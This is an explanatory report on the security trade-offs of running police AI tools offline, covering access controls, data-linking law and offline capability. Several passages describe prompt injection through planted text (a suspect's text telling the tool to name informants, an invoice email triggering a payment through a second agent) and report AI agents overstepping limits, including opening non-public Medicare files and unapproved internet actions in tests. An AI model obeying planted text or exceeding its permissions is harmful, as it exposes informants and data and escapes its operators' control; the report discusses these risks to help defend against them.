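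If a force refuses to give a supplier permanent remote access, an intruder who takes over the supplier's systems can't use that connection to reach the tool, though repairs take longer. How much security the force gains depends on how it handles the work the supplier would have done remotely. A large supplier may have staff watching for intruders all night, while a small police department may have nobody to notice that its AI server is overdue for an update.

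### False content that comes in

In 2025, Britain's West Midlands Police included an AI error in intelligence supporting the decision to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself and said it came from Microsoft Copilot.

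Language models make this kind of mistake because they generate text that is likely to follow what came before, whether or not it is true. Two real clubs that both play in European competitions make a plausible fixture. An offline model can invent a match just as easily, so isolation would not have protected the force from this error. It could even have made the error harder to catch, because the obvious check is to look up the fixture on the web.

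With a connection, an assistant can also pick up errors from web pages that are wrong or deliberately misleading. Suppose the investigator's suspect keeps a website for a company that closed years ago. An assistant might read the site and report that the company is still trading. An officer who opened the page would at least see whose website it was, but a one-line summary may leave that out.

False content is therefore a weak argument for cutting a tool off from the network. A force is better protected if it requires the assistant to show the source of each claim and an officer to check the claim before it goes into a document. A log of questions and answers would also help. With one, West Midlands Police could have traced the match to Copilot before its chief constable gave MPs the wrong explanation.

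### Tools that act beyond their task

An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it may take one its user never asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unapproved internet actions in 10 of 122 test runs with safeguards switched off.

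A force can't treat the second figure, about 8%, as the chance that its own agent will misbehave. The testers had switched off safeguards that a police tool would normally keep. The rate also depends on the model, the task and the software tools available, all of which would differ for a police agent. An assistant that can only search local files can't act on the internet. One that can browse the web unsupervised for hours might overstep more or less often than the agents in the tests, and the force could find out only by testing that particular tool.

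Planted text makes the problem worse because it lets an attacker choose the action. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can use the agent's software tools directly. If the agent can send email, the team should ask what a suspect would do with a police email account. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a suspect's messages would then be unable to send anything or change any record, because the suspect isn't allowed to do either.

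Cutting the external connection keeps an agent out of other people's systems. This matters to a police force because an officer who enters a computer system without authority may break the law and spoil the evidence found there, and the force is unlikely to be excused because its software did it. Inside the police network, only the agent's permissions limit what it can change.

Many police tools don't raise this problem because they only produce text for an officer to read. If the team limits the investigator's assistant to searching and reading, the assistant can do little beyond its task, even with a network connection.

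### When the supplier's service fails or changes

A police force can use a hosted model only while the supplier's service is running. On 12 and 13 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot for about 24 hours. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports problems in 74 countries and territories and lists Australia's federal police among the organisations affected. IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft traced the outage to a software defect in its network equipment, so a service can fail without an attack. Three days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had higher than normal error rates across its models and services.

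Some tools depend on a supplier in ways their users don't expect. In the same week, Amazon's cloud had trouble with several services in its Virginia region, including one that customers use to sign in. If officers sign in through a cloud service, its failure could lock them all out even when the model runs on the force's own server. The security team can find such dependencies by disconnecting the tool for a morning and seeing what stops working.

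Outages are a weaker reason for isolation than they first appear. Microsoft restored its service in about a day, while Curry County spent more than a month without its own network. The events differ because a defect caused Microsoft's outage and an attack caused Curry County's, but few police forces could assign as many engineers to a fault as Microsoft can. A force whose only AI server breaks at the weekend may wait until Monday for someone to look at it. For most case work, a day without an AI summary is an inconvenience because officers can read the file themselves.

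Changes to the service are harder to notice than outages. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers got a safer product without doing anything, which is an advantage of hosted services. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft also changed Copilot to remove some links and images from incoming material. Copilot could therefore handle the same email differently before and after the repair, although the customer had changed nothing.

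A supplier may also replace a model with a newer one, suspend it or retire it. The force then has to test the replacement, because a prompt that produced careful summaries with the old model may produce worse ones with the new one. If the supplier withdraws the model at short notice, the tool may stop working before the force has found another. Vermont's police lost Valcour overnight and were without it for weeks, even though their officials had agreed to the shutdown.

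It can be hard to show in court how the tool reached a result. Suppose an assistant searched 10,000 messages in 2026 and picked out 40 as relevant, and the case comes to trial in 2028. The defence may ask whether the tool missed messages that would help the accused, and its expert may want to run the search again, which is impossible if the supplier has retired the model. The successor model might pick out a different 40, and the court would not know whether the first search was faulty or the two models differ.

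A force that runs an open-weight model can keep the exact model file, the settings, the instructions and the version of the document search. Even then, running the model again may not produce identical wording, because most systems choose each token partly at random and small differences between processors can alter the result. The force can reduce this variation by fixing the random choices and using the same equipment. It could also repeat the search many times and tell the court how often the 40 messages appear.

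This advantage comes from controlling the model, so the force would have it even if the server were connected to the internet. A force that uses a hosted model can get part of the same advantage by contract, if the supplier agrees to keep a named version available and to give notice before retiring it. In either case, the force should save every question, every passage the tool retrieved and every answer. With those records, an expert can compare the 40 chosen messages with the full 10,000 by hand, even if the model no longer exists.

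## Which police databases the tool may read

Taking an AI tool offline limits what information can leave the force, but the tool can still show officers records they have no right to see. It can also combine records that the law keeps apart, producing information about people that no single record contains. The security team therefore has to decide which databases the tool may read and whose access rights it uses.

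### One account for every officer

A database usually restricts what it shows based on the account used to make the request. The easiest way to connect an AI tool is to give it its own account, with access to everything any of its users might need. Every request then comes from the same account, so the database can't distinguish one officer from another.

Suppose two officers ask what the police know about a certain warehouse. Officer A handles informants and may read the informant file. Officer B investigates burglaries and may not. The file contains a report from a night guard at the warehouse who secretly helps the police. If the tool has one powerful account, B's question goes through four steps:

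1. B signs in and types the question.
2. The tool searches every database under its own account, which has access to the informant file.
3. The search ranks the guard's report among the best matches and passes it to the model.
4. The model answers that stolen goods arrive on Thursdays, according to a guard on the night shift.

B can now work out who the informant is, without having tried to. Nobody attacked the system, and no data left the building.

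If the tool instead searches with each user's own access rights, the database withholds the informant file from B's search at the second step, so the model never receives the guard's report.

| Who asks | Tool with one powerful account | Tool that passes on the user's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A, cleared for the informant file | Burglary reports and the guard's report | Burglary reports and the guard's report |
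| Officer B, not cleared | Burglary reports and the guard's report | Burglary reports only |

A gets the same answer either way, so a team that tests the tool only with a senior officer's login will miss the fault.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a name from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept its own statistics. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that folder asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote the bills.

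Language models make the problem worse because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, their developers generally don't train them to question a user's authority. A suspect could also plant text that instructs the tool to search for informants and name them in the summary. If the tool has only the user's access rights, that search finds nothing the user couldn't have found.

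### Read-only access and per-user permissions

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. A tool that summarises files doesn't need to change them, so the team can give it read-only access. This stops the tool from altering or deleting a record, whether because of a fault or planted text. Read-only access would not have protected the informant, because the tool only had to read to answer B's question.

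Read-only access can also fail when one AI agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the payment request, but not the read-only limit, to a second agent that handles finance. The second agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. A police force should therefore set the limit in the database itself, for every account the tool can use, rather than rely on an instruction to the model.

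Per-user permissions decide what each officer's search may return. They work best if the software applies them before retrieval, so that forbidden text never reaches the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that answer from retrieved documents, explains that permission rules can hardly constrain a model once it has the text. The review also describes software that removes individual details from a document before the model receives it, so an officer could read a burglary report without seeing the witness's address.

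Some systems instead remove sensitive details from the finished answer, an approach that *Permit* (2026) mentions alongside filtering the documents. This is riskier because a filter might delete the guard's name but leave in "on the night shift", which is enough to identify him.

Another weak option is to tell the model who is asking and rely on it to withhold restricted information. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that turn ordinary questions into database queries, under rules about what each role could see. The researchers compared instructions in the prompt, a separate checking step and extra training. Checking made refusals more accurate and training helped too, but the models that leaked less also tended to refuse legitimate questions. A database that looks up B's name on an access list avoids this trade-off because it doesn't have to interpret the question.

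Per-user permissions work only if the access list is correct. If an officer moves to traffic duty and nobody updates the list, that officer can still search the informant file. Many lists also allow too much access, because officers searching by hand would never have found the interesting files among the thousands they could open. An AI search finds them in seconds, so a force should review its existing permissions before it connects the tool.

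Links between records create another gap. B may be allowed to open a suspect's record but not the informant file, which is linked to it through a phone number. If the software checks B's rights only at the start, the tool can follow the links to the informant file. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permission at every link. Such protections commonly make a system slower, less useful or worse at finding the right material, according to the survey.

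The software can also fail to apply a rule. In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, even though customers had set a policy to prevent it. A coding error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders caused the fault, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers first reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has since deployed a fix. The case shows that a label doesn't protect emails in a folder where the software ignores it. It isn't evidence that employees read each other's mail, because those folders belong to the user's own mailbox. A police force can look for such gaps by planting a dummy record in each restricted folder and searching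 for it from an account without clearance.

Even a correct refusal can reveal that a secret file exists, for example if the tool tells B that it has withheld one document about the warehouse. For informant files, the tool should give the same answer it would give if no file existed.

### Copies in the search index and the tool's memory

The document search works from an index of passages and vectors made from the files. If the index doesn't copy the files' access rules, a protected file may have an unprotected duplicate there. Deleting the passages and keeping only the vectors doesn't solve this, because researchers have reconstructed text from vectors.

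The index can also be out of date. If a court orders the police to delete a record on Monday but the index doesn't update until Sunday, the tool could quote the deleted record all week. The team should set a maximum delay for deletions and for changes to permissions, and check that the tool meets it. The same limits should apply to backups of the index.

Some assistants have a memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations. If A asks about the warehouse and the tool saves the answer in a memory that all users share, B may receive it the next day, even though the search applied B's permissions correctly. Giving each user a separate memory prevents this, but A's memory still contains the guard's report after A moves to traffic duty. It is safer to keep memory within one case and delete it when the officer's access to that case ends, though many forces could do without memory altogether.

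A model trained on case files would be even harder to control, because nobody can attach an access list to its parameters. Minnesota's ban on training with criminal justice information (CJI) avoids this problem.

### The German judgment of 2023

Permissions can block access to forbidden files, but an officer can still combine many permitted ones. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined this problem in *Automated data analysis*, its judgment of 16 February 2023 on police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg.

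Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham platform in 2017 and called it hessenDATA. It combined three police databases with other material, including phone connection records, data from seized phones and messages between police stations. It had no direct access to social networks, because security rules kept the police system off the internet, so its main risks came from inside the police network. By the court hearing in December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it.

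The court gave two reasons why linking databases is itself an intrusion, even if the police collected all the data lawfully. One is that the police collect data for a particular purpose and need a separate legal basis to use it for another. For data from intrusive surveillance, the test is whether the constitution would allow the police to collect it again for the new purpose by similarly intrusive means.

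The other reason is that linking data creates new information. A traffic accident report, a phone's location and an old noise complaint may each reveal little about a person, but together they can show where that person goes, whom they meet and how they live. The court observed that the older rules on the purposes for which police may use data come from a time when people did this work by hand, and the effort limited how much they could learn. Automation removes that limit and increases the risk that the police investigate someone who has done nothing wrong.

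The court did not ban automated analysis, but it made the required justification depend on how intrusive an analysis the law allowed, regardless of how the police actually used that power.

| What the law lets the police do | What the court requires |
|---|---|
| Analyse almost any data by almost any method | At least an identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
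| Analyse less data by more limited methods, so that the intrusion is less serious | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable importance, or a lower level of danger to something especially important |
| Learn no more than officers could find out slowly by hand | Keeping to the rules on purpose may be enough |

An identifiable danger exists only when specific facts indicate what kind of incident could happen within a foreseeable time and who is likely to be involved. Hesse and Hamburg had placed almost no limits on data or methods, yet their laws allowed analysis to prevent serious crimes before any such danger existed. The court struck down that part of Hamburg's law at once and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own, under strict interim conditions. Hesse's provision had been the basis for about 12,000 of the 14,000 cases there. The court left in place the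 power to analyse data to avert a danger, because the complaints against it were inadmissible.

A legislature that wants to allow analysis at an earlier stage must regulate, in the law itself, which datasets the police may add and which methods they may use. It must exclude data from home surveillance and remote computer searches. Unless it restricts the data very tightly, it must also limit access to qualified officers. The law must explicitly rule out self-learning systems. The court used this term for AI in general, but its main concern was software that refines its own profiles of suspects. It is unclear whether a language model with fixed parameters counts, so a German force would need legal advice before using one for this kind of analysis.

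The judgment set off a wave of new federal and state legislation, according to Bäuerle (2026) in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. Complaints against two of the new laws are pending. Police in four states now analyse data with Palantir's software, according to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*, an interview with Franziska Görlitz of the GFF, a civil rights organisation that brings such complaints. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) argue that the simplest way to reduce the intrusion is to include fewer datasets, and that lawmakers have done too little of this.

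Botta (2026) goes further in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, arguing that merging police data into a permanent pool is a serious intrusion even before anyone searches it, and that the new laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage limits for the pool. If he is right, this also affects document search, because a tool that indexes a force's entire records system in advance builds a similar pool, while one that indexes only the current case does not. The court has not ruled on this argument.

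### Separate indexes and a stated reason

A force can build a separate index for each purpose, such as one for burglary investigations and another for child protection. The court gave purpose-based access rights and the technical separation of datasets as examples of suitable safeguards. Separate indexes also limit the damage from a faulty permission check, because a search of the burglary index can't return a child protection file that isn't in it.

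Limiting which databases the tool may read fails if the police put records in the wrong index or can't tell which one they belong in. Hesse had a legal duty to label data, but witnesses at the hearing agreed that nobody was doing so. Its case management system held records on victims, witnesses and people who had been in traffic accidents. When asked how the police could know whether each item was relevant, the interior ministry replied that one could never rule out its relevance.

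Baden-Württemberg planned a stricter arrangement for its own Palantir platform. The interior ministry describes it in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2025). The draft law let the platform continuously combine only a closed list of police data sources. Officers could add other material, such as data from a seized phone, only for an individual case, and only if facts connected the phone to the search. They had to add internet material by hand. The draft also excluded case management data about uninvolved people, but this again depended on correct labels.

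Police can come to use a tool for more purposes over time, even if the technical separation works. Bavarian politicians justified the state's platform, VeRA, mainly by citing threats such as terrorist attacks. Heise's *Palantir* reports that police used it almost a hundred times between September 2024 and May 2025, including more than twenty times for other purposes, such as property crime. Bavaria's interior ministry replied that the law allows this. The state's data protection commissioner fears that routine use would expose many innocent people to police action. A force that wants to keep the purpose narrow therefore has to define it narrowly in writing at the start.

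The tool can also require a case number and a reason before each search. This discourages officers from looking up a neighbour out of curiosity and gives reviewers a record to check. But an officer can enter the number of any open case and give a reason as vague as "investigation". The control is much stronger if the tool confirms that the officer is assigned to the case and searches only the records connected with it.

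Hesse's law allowed analysis only in "justified individual cases", but the court found that this phrase imposed almost no limit. Hesse's interior minister had explained that an individual case could be a whole project linked to an investigation, and the police treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every case. The court requires the police to give written reasons for using particular datasets in each case. Baden-Württemberg planned to require a written order from the head of the police authority, except in emergencies. This requirement is harder to satisfy with a single word, but it is too slow for everyday questions about a case file.

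### Logs and misuse by staff

Permissions can't stop an officer who is allowed to see the records from using them for a private reason, such as finding a former partner's new address. Logs can expose this, and officers who know that someone reads the logs are less likely to try. The log should record who asked and the stated reason, along with the questions, retrieved passages and answers, which the force should save for court anyway. Reviewers need the retrieved passages because a harmless question can bring up a sensitive file.

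If the tool reads every database under its own account, the logs also become less useful, because each database records only that the tool opened the file. To identify the user, an investigator has to match those entries with the tool's own log, which may be impossible if the clocks differ or the tool kept no log.

A log does little unless someone reviews it. The court accepts random checks as a form of oversight, and Baden-Württemberg planned spot checks that need no prior suspicion. But random checks alone miss a lot. If reviewers examine 1% of searches, an officer who makes one improper search has a 99% chance of escaping notice, and one who makes 50 still has a chance of about 60%. Reviewers should also look for warning signs, such as searches for colleagues, celebrities, or people who share the officer's surname or address. Many of these searches will be innocent, so someone needs time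 to ask about them.

The log is itself a sensitive database, since it shows what the police are investigating and may contain passages from the informant file. The people who run the tool shouldn't be able to edit it, and the reviewers shouldn't work for the officers whose searches they check.

### The case for linking databases

Every control that keeps records apart can also hide a connection that would help solve a crime. Hesse made this argument when it introduced its law, saying that separate systems, each with its own users and purposes, let signs of danger go unnoticed. It cited the murders by the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that killed ten people in several German states between 2000 and 2007, and wrote in its explanatory memorandum that the case had made problems with information flow particularly evident.

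The NSU case supports better data sharing, but it doesn't prove that a linked platform would have caught the killers. Investigators already knew that the same pistol had been used in nine of the murders, yet for years they suspected organised crime. A platform might have given them more names without changing whom they suspected.

Other evidence for linking comes mainly from the governments that use it. WNOZ's *Hessens Verfassungsschutz setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software* reports that Hesse's interior minister credits hessenDATA with several successful investigations, but these don't show how many cases the police would have solved without it. Baden-Württemberg's ministry cited the deadly 2024 attacks in Mannheim and Solingen. Kontext's *Grüne Urabstimmung* objects that neither attacker had previously come to police attention, so software limited to police data would have held no records of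 them.

The court accepted that automated analysis can produce useful intelligence that the police couldn't obtain as effectively by less intrusive means. Linking data can also protect innocent people by bringing in records that an assistant confined to one case file would miss. Baden-Württemberg's ministry notes that prison records can rule out a suspect who was in custody at the time of a crime, and that phone location data can rule out one who was elsewhere.

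The investigator's assistant could search only the assigned case by default, and search other cases when the officer gives a written reason. For some restricted records, the wider search could report that a match exists and name the unit to contact, without showing the contents. That unit can then decide whether the officer needs to know more. Even this search should exclude informant files, because a match on the warehouse would itself put the guard at risk.

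## What the tool loses without a connection

Once the security team has settled which records an assistant may read, it can work out what the investigator would lose without an external connection. An offline assistant can still transcribe interviews, but it can't search the web. It can also answer questions about the law or recent events, but it gets more of them wrong as time passes. Isolation also affects which models the force can run, what it spends on computers and staff, and how quickly it can repair security flaws.

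### Functions that work, get worse or stop

| Function | Offline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews and calls | Works | The recording and the model are on police machines |
| Translating messages | Works | The model may not know the newest slang |
| Summarising case files | Works | The file supplies the facts |
| Searching files the police hold | Works | The search index is on police machines |
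| Searching CCTV and body-camera video | Works | It needs more computing power than text |
| Answering questions about law and procedure | Gets worse | Rules change after the model's training ends |
| Answering questions about recent events | Gets much worse | The model has never read about them |
| Looking up companies, people or websites | Stops | The information is on the internet |
| Anything that uses a hosted model | Stops | The model is on a supplier's computers |
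| Checks that need a supplier's server | Stops | One example is Magnet's check on whether a video is authentic |

"Works" means only that the function runs, and a weaker model may still miss a contradiction between two statements or mistranscribe a local accent. The Complex Social Interactions Lab suggests open-weight models for several of these jobs, such as Google's Gemma 3 for translation, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL for video and Mistral's Ministral-3 for laptops in patrol cars. These suggestions are not test results, so a force would need to try the models on its own material.

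A function that could run offline may also be unavailable in practice. If a supplier sells its transcription software only as a hosted service, a force that requires offline tools has to buy from another supplier.

### Questions about recent facts

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on facts that changed after that date, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. Without web search, it answered 24 of 103 questions correctly, or 23.3%. With search, it answered 93.5% correctly. Both percentages exclude questions it declined to answer.

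*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on details in that day's BBC news. Those tested both with and without search scored 89–97% with it and 51–61% without it. This is close to a worst case for an offline tool, because the researchers deliberately chose facts that had changed. Both sets of scores are inflated, since each question offered five possible answers and guessing alone would get 20%. When the researchers removed the options in a separate test with search on, scores fell by 16–17 percentage points on average.

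Search adds much less when a question mainly requires reasoning. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) note in *LiveNewsBench* that search raised GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, only from 24.8% to 30.7%. Summarising a witness statement probably depends even less on search, because the statement already contains the facts.

The overall loss in accuracy therefore depends on the share of questions that concern recent facts. If 5% do, and the tool performs like Luna, isolation lowers its overall accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points (5% of the 70-point difference). If half do, the loss is about 35 points. A force can estimate its own share by checking how many of a few hundred past questions from officers concern recent facts.

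Buying a larger model may not make up for the loss of search. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, reports that a smaller model with search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger one without it. But some models gain much less from search than others. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested two models small enough for a good workstation on French trivia questions, using the same search tool for both. With search, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 47% to 79%, while the older Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 51% to 63%. The researchers suggest that the difference depends on how well each model writes search queries. A police force that connects an older model may therefore benefit less than it expects.

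### Replacing the web with a stored library

A force can recover part of the loss by keeping current reference material on its own machines. Walters and colleagues gave models a fixed list of ten search results for each question, always including a page with the answer. With these results, six open-weight configurations answered 85.8–95.4% of the open questions correctly. The experiment suggests that having the right page matters most, and a page stored on a police server could work as well as one fetched from the web.

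The models did better still when they were given the correct page. In a test on sports facts, Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted an outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to choose from search results, but in none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved from 11 errors in 47 cases to 1 in 50. A good document library doesn't fully make up for a weak model, since the smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the correct page in its prompt.

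Statutes, charging guidance and procedure manuals suit a library well, because the force knows in advance that officers will ask about them. The tool might even be able to answer the investigator's question about a company, because Companies House, which keeps Britain's company register, publishes a free monthly file of live companies that a force could copy onto its own network. But a company can stay on the register after it stops trading, and the file has no information about a website the owner put up last week. Someone also has to keep the library up to date, or the tool will give outdated law to officers who trust it.

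A connected tool can also get recent facts wrong. Walters and colleagues asked Luna on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was still chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said he was, although he had been replaced on 1 March. With its normal web search, Luna answered using only the extracts in the search results more than half the time.

Chatbots can also accept a false premise in a question. This may affect police more than most users, because officers' questions often rest on what a suspect or witness has told them, which may be false. When Suzgun and colleagues put a subtle falsehood into their questions, chatbots that had scored 88–96% fell to 19–70%, and the worst accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. If an investigator asks when a firm moved its warehouse to Leeds, and the firm never had one there, a connected assistant may well supply a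 date.

### How good a model the force can run

An offline force usually has to choose among open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap was 8 points, about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores all come from the May 2026 version of the index:

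| Model | Released | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Closed | 159.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open-weight | 151.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 142.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open-weight | 140.8 |

The scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5. Developers of both kinds of model have released newer ones since May.

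Other estimates of the gap are mostly longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from this result, so it doesn't show how well an open-weight model would summarise a case file. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months for cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that American government testers found DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months overall.

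The size of the gap depends on the task. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the same testers at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open-weight model released that June. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, between two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and GPT-5.5 (95.5%). On a test that involved rewriting whole programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% and 78.0% for the closed models.

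Summarising one statement is probably more like answering the short questions, and working through thousands of documents as an agent is more like rewriting a program, but neither test used police work. A force could write invented case files, plant contradictions in them and count how many each model finds. Because the files are invented, the force could safely send them to a hosted model too and compare the results directly.

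A force shouldn't rely on the developer's own figures for this. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Many forces would be further behind than these estimates suggest, because they won't run the best open-weight model. It may be too large for their computers, or they may refuse to use a Chinese model, which would rule out Kimi and GLM. The Complex Social Interactions Lab recommends OpenAI's gpt-oss for offline research across databases. The larger version scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, near the score of a closed model from February 2025, so a force that used it in May 2026 was more than a year behind the best hosted models.

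This matters only if the older model does the job badly. A model that summarises burglary files well in 2026 will summarise similar files just as well in 2028. AISI also counts it as a benefit that no supplier can change or withdraw the model. A force can also ask suppliers of closed models whether they would install one on disconnected hardware. This could narrow the gap, though the force would depend on the supplier for new versions and might not be able to inspect the model.

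### How much memory a model needs

To run a large model at a useful speed, a force needs processors with enough memory to hold all the model's parameters. The memory needed, in gigabytes (GB), is the number of parameters in billions times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter needs 70 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 GB.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB processors | Memory at 8 bits | 80 GB processors |
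|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 | 70 GB | 1 |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | 120 GB | 2 |
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 7 | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 2,800 GB | 35 |

The last row is the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed reports that its licence allows internal use, so the main obstacle for a police force would be the hardware. Even with that hardware, the force wouldn't get the best results on every task. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model performed significantly below the most recent closed models.

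Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but rounds its value, which can make the model less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced the developer's scores on two tests to check that the compression hadn't done significant harm. The check did not cover 4 bits, so a force that compresses a model further should test it again.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading. For each token, Llama 3.1 70B stores two sets of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers, or about 0.33 MB per token at two bytes per number. A case file of 100,000 tokens, roughly 75,000 words, would need 33 GB, almost as much as the compressed model itself.

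The model and that file together use 68 GB of an 80 GB processor's memory. A second officer who opened a file of the same length would have to wait, because the total would rise to 101 GB. If the document search instead sends the model only 5,000 tokens of relevant passages per question, each question needs about 1.6 GB, and the processor can handle about 27 at once. The force should therefore find out how officers will use the tool before it chooses a server.

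With seven processors, the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would have only 35 GB of working memory left, about enough for one long file if the model used memory at the same rate. An eighth processor would raise this to 115 GB.

### Staff and idle computers

A force that buys a server pays for it whether or not anyone is using it. If detectives use the assistant for 40 hours a week, the server is idle for the other 128, or 76% of the time. The force can use some of those hours to transcribe interviews or index new files overnight. It could also rent processors in a cloud account that it controls, which may be cheaper but brings back an external connection.

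A force using a hosted model usually pays by the amount of text processed. If 30 detectives each ask 20 questions a day, at 5,000 tokens a question, they use 66 million tokens over 22 working days. AISI's test runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 per 100 million tokens at advertised prices. At that rate, the monthly bill would be about $56. Police questions would probably cost more, because AISI's long runs repeat much of the same text and suppliers often charge less for repeated text. A service approved for police data may also cost more. But even at ten times the price, the bill would be about $560 a month, so a force of this size is unlikely to save money by buying a large server and would have to justify the purchase on security grounds. The calculation would be different for a force that wants to transcribe every hour of its body-camera video.

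The server also needs people to run it. In *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, Galpin-Swan (2026) argues that buying processors and installing an open-weight model is only the start. An offline organisation must also build or buy the monitoring, user accounts, audit records and connecting software that a large cloud company would supply. A force can check its plans against his list, but he gives no cost figures, and his employer, DXC Technology, sells this kind of engineering.

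Cover outside office hours is expensive. A week has 168 hours, and an employee works about 35 of them after leave and training, so a force needs about five people to keep one on duty at all times.

### Slower repairs and less outside help

Isolation can make a tool less secure in some ways. When a supplier publishes a patch to repair a security flaw, attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. AI has made this much easier. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model produced 8 working attacks from 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, and 8 more from 21 patches for the core of Windows. Attackers may be able to do the same with an open-weight model. Epoch AI used one, GLM 5.3, to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, from patches that had been published but had not yet reached users.

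One attacker took nine hours to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack and aim it at government customers, according to a security researcher quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before.

Patches reach an offline force later because staff have to bring each one in. With monthly deliveries, a patch waits 15 days on average and up to 30, plus any time for testing. With weekly deliveries, the average wait is three or four days. Connected companies are often slow to patch too, so a well-organised offline team could still be faster than many of them.

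An attacker can't reach an offline tool from the internet, so the delay in patching matters less for flaws that can be exploited only that way. But a suspect can put a harmful file on a phone, and the police will transfer it to the tool themselves. A force that can't install every patch at once should therefore start with the programs that open seized documents, images and videos.

The supplier can't monitor an offline tool for problems either. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users and improve its safeguards as weaknesses appear, but loses these options once people can download the model. An offline tool keeps staff's questions private from the supplier, but only the force can then detect misuse by staff, using its own logs and reviewers.

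Open-weight models may also be easier to manipulate through planted text. CAISI tested this by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software that kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Isolation stops a manipulated model from sending files to an attacker, but a force that switches to a weaker model to get that protection may face a higher risk of distorted summaries.

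### Officers who use public chatbots instead

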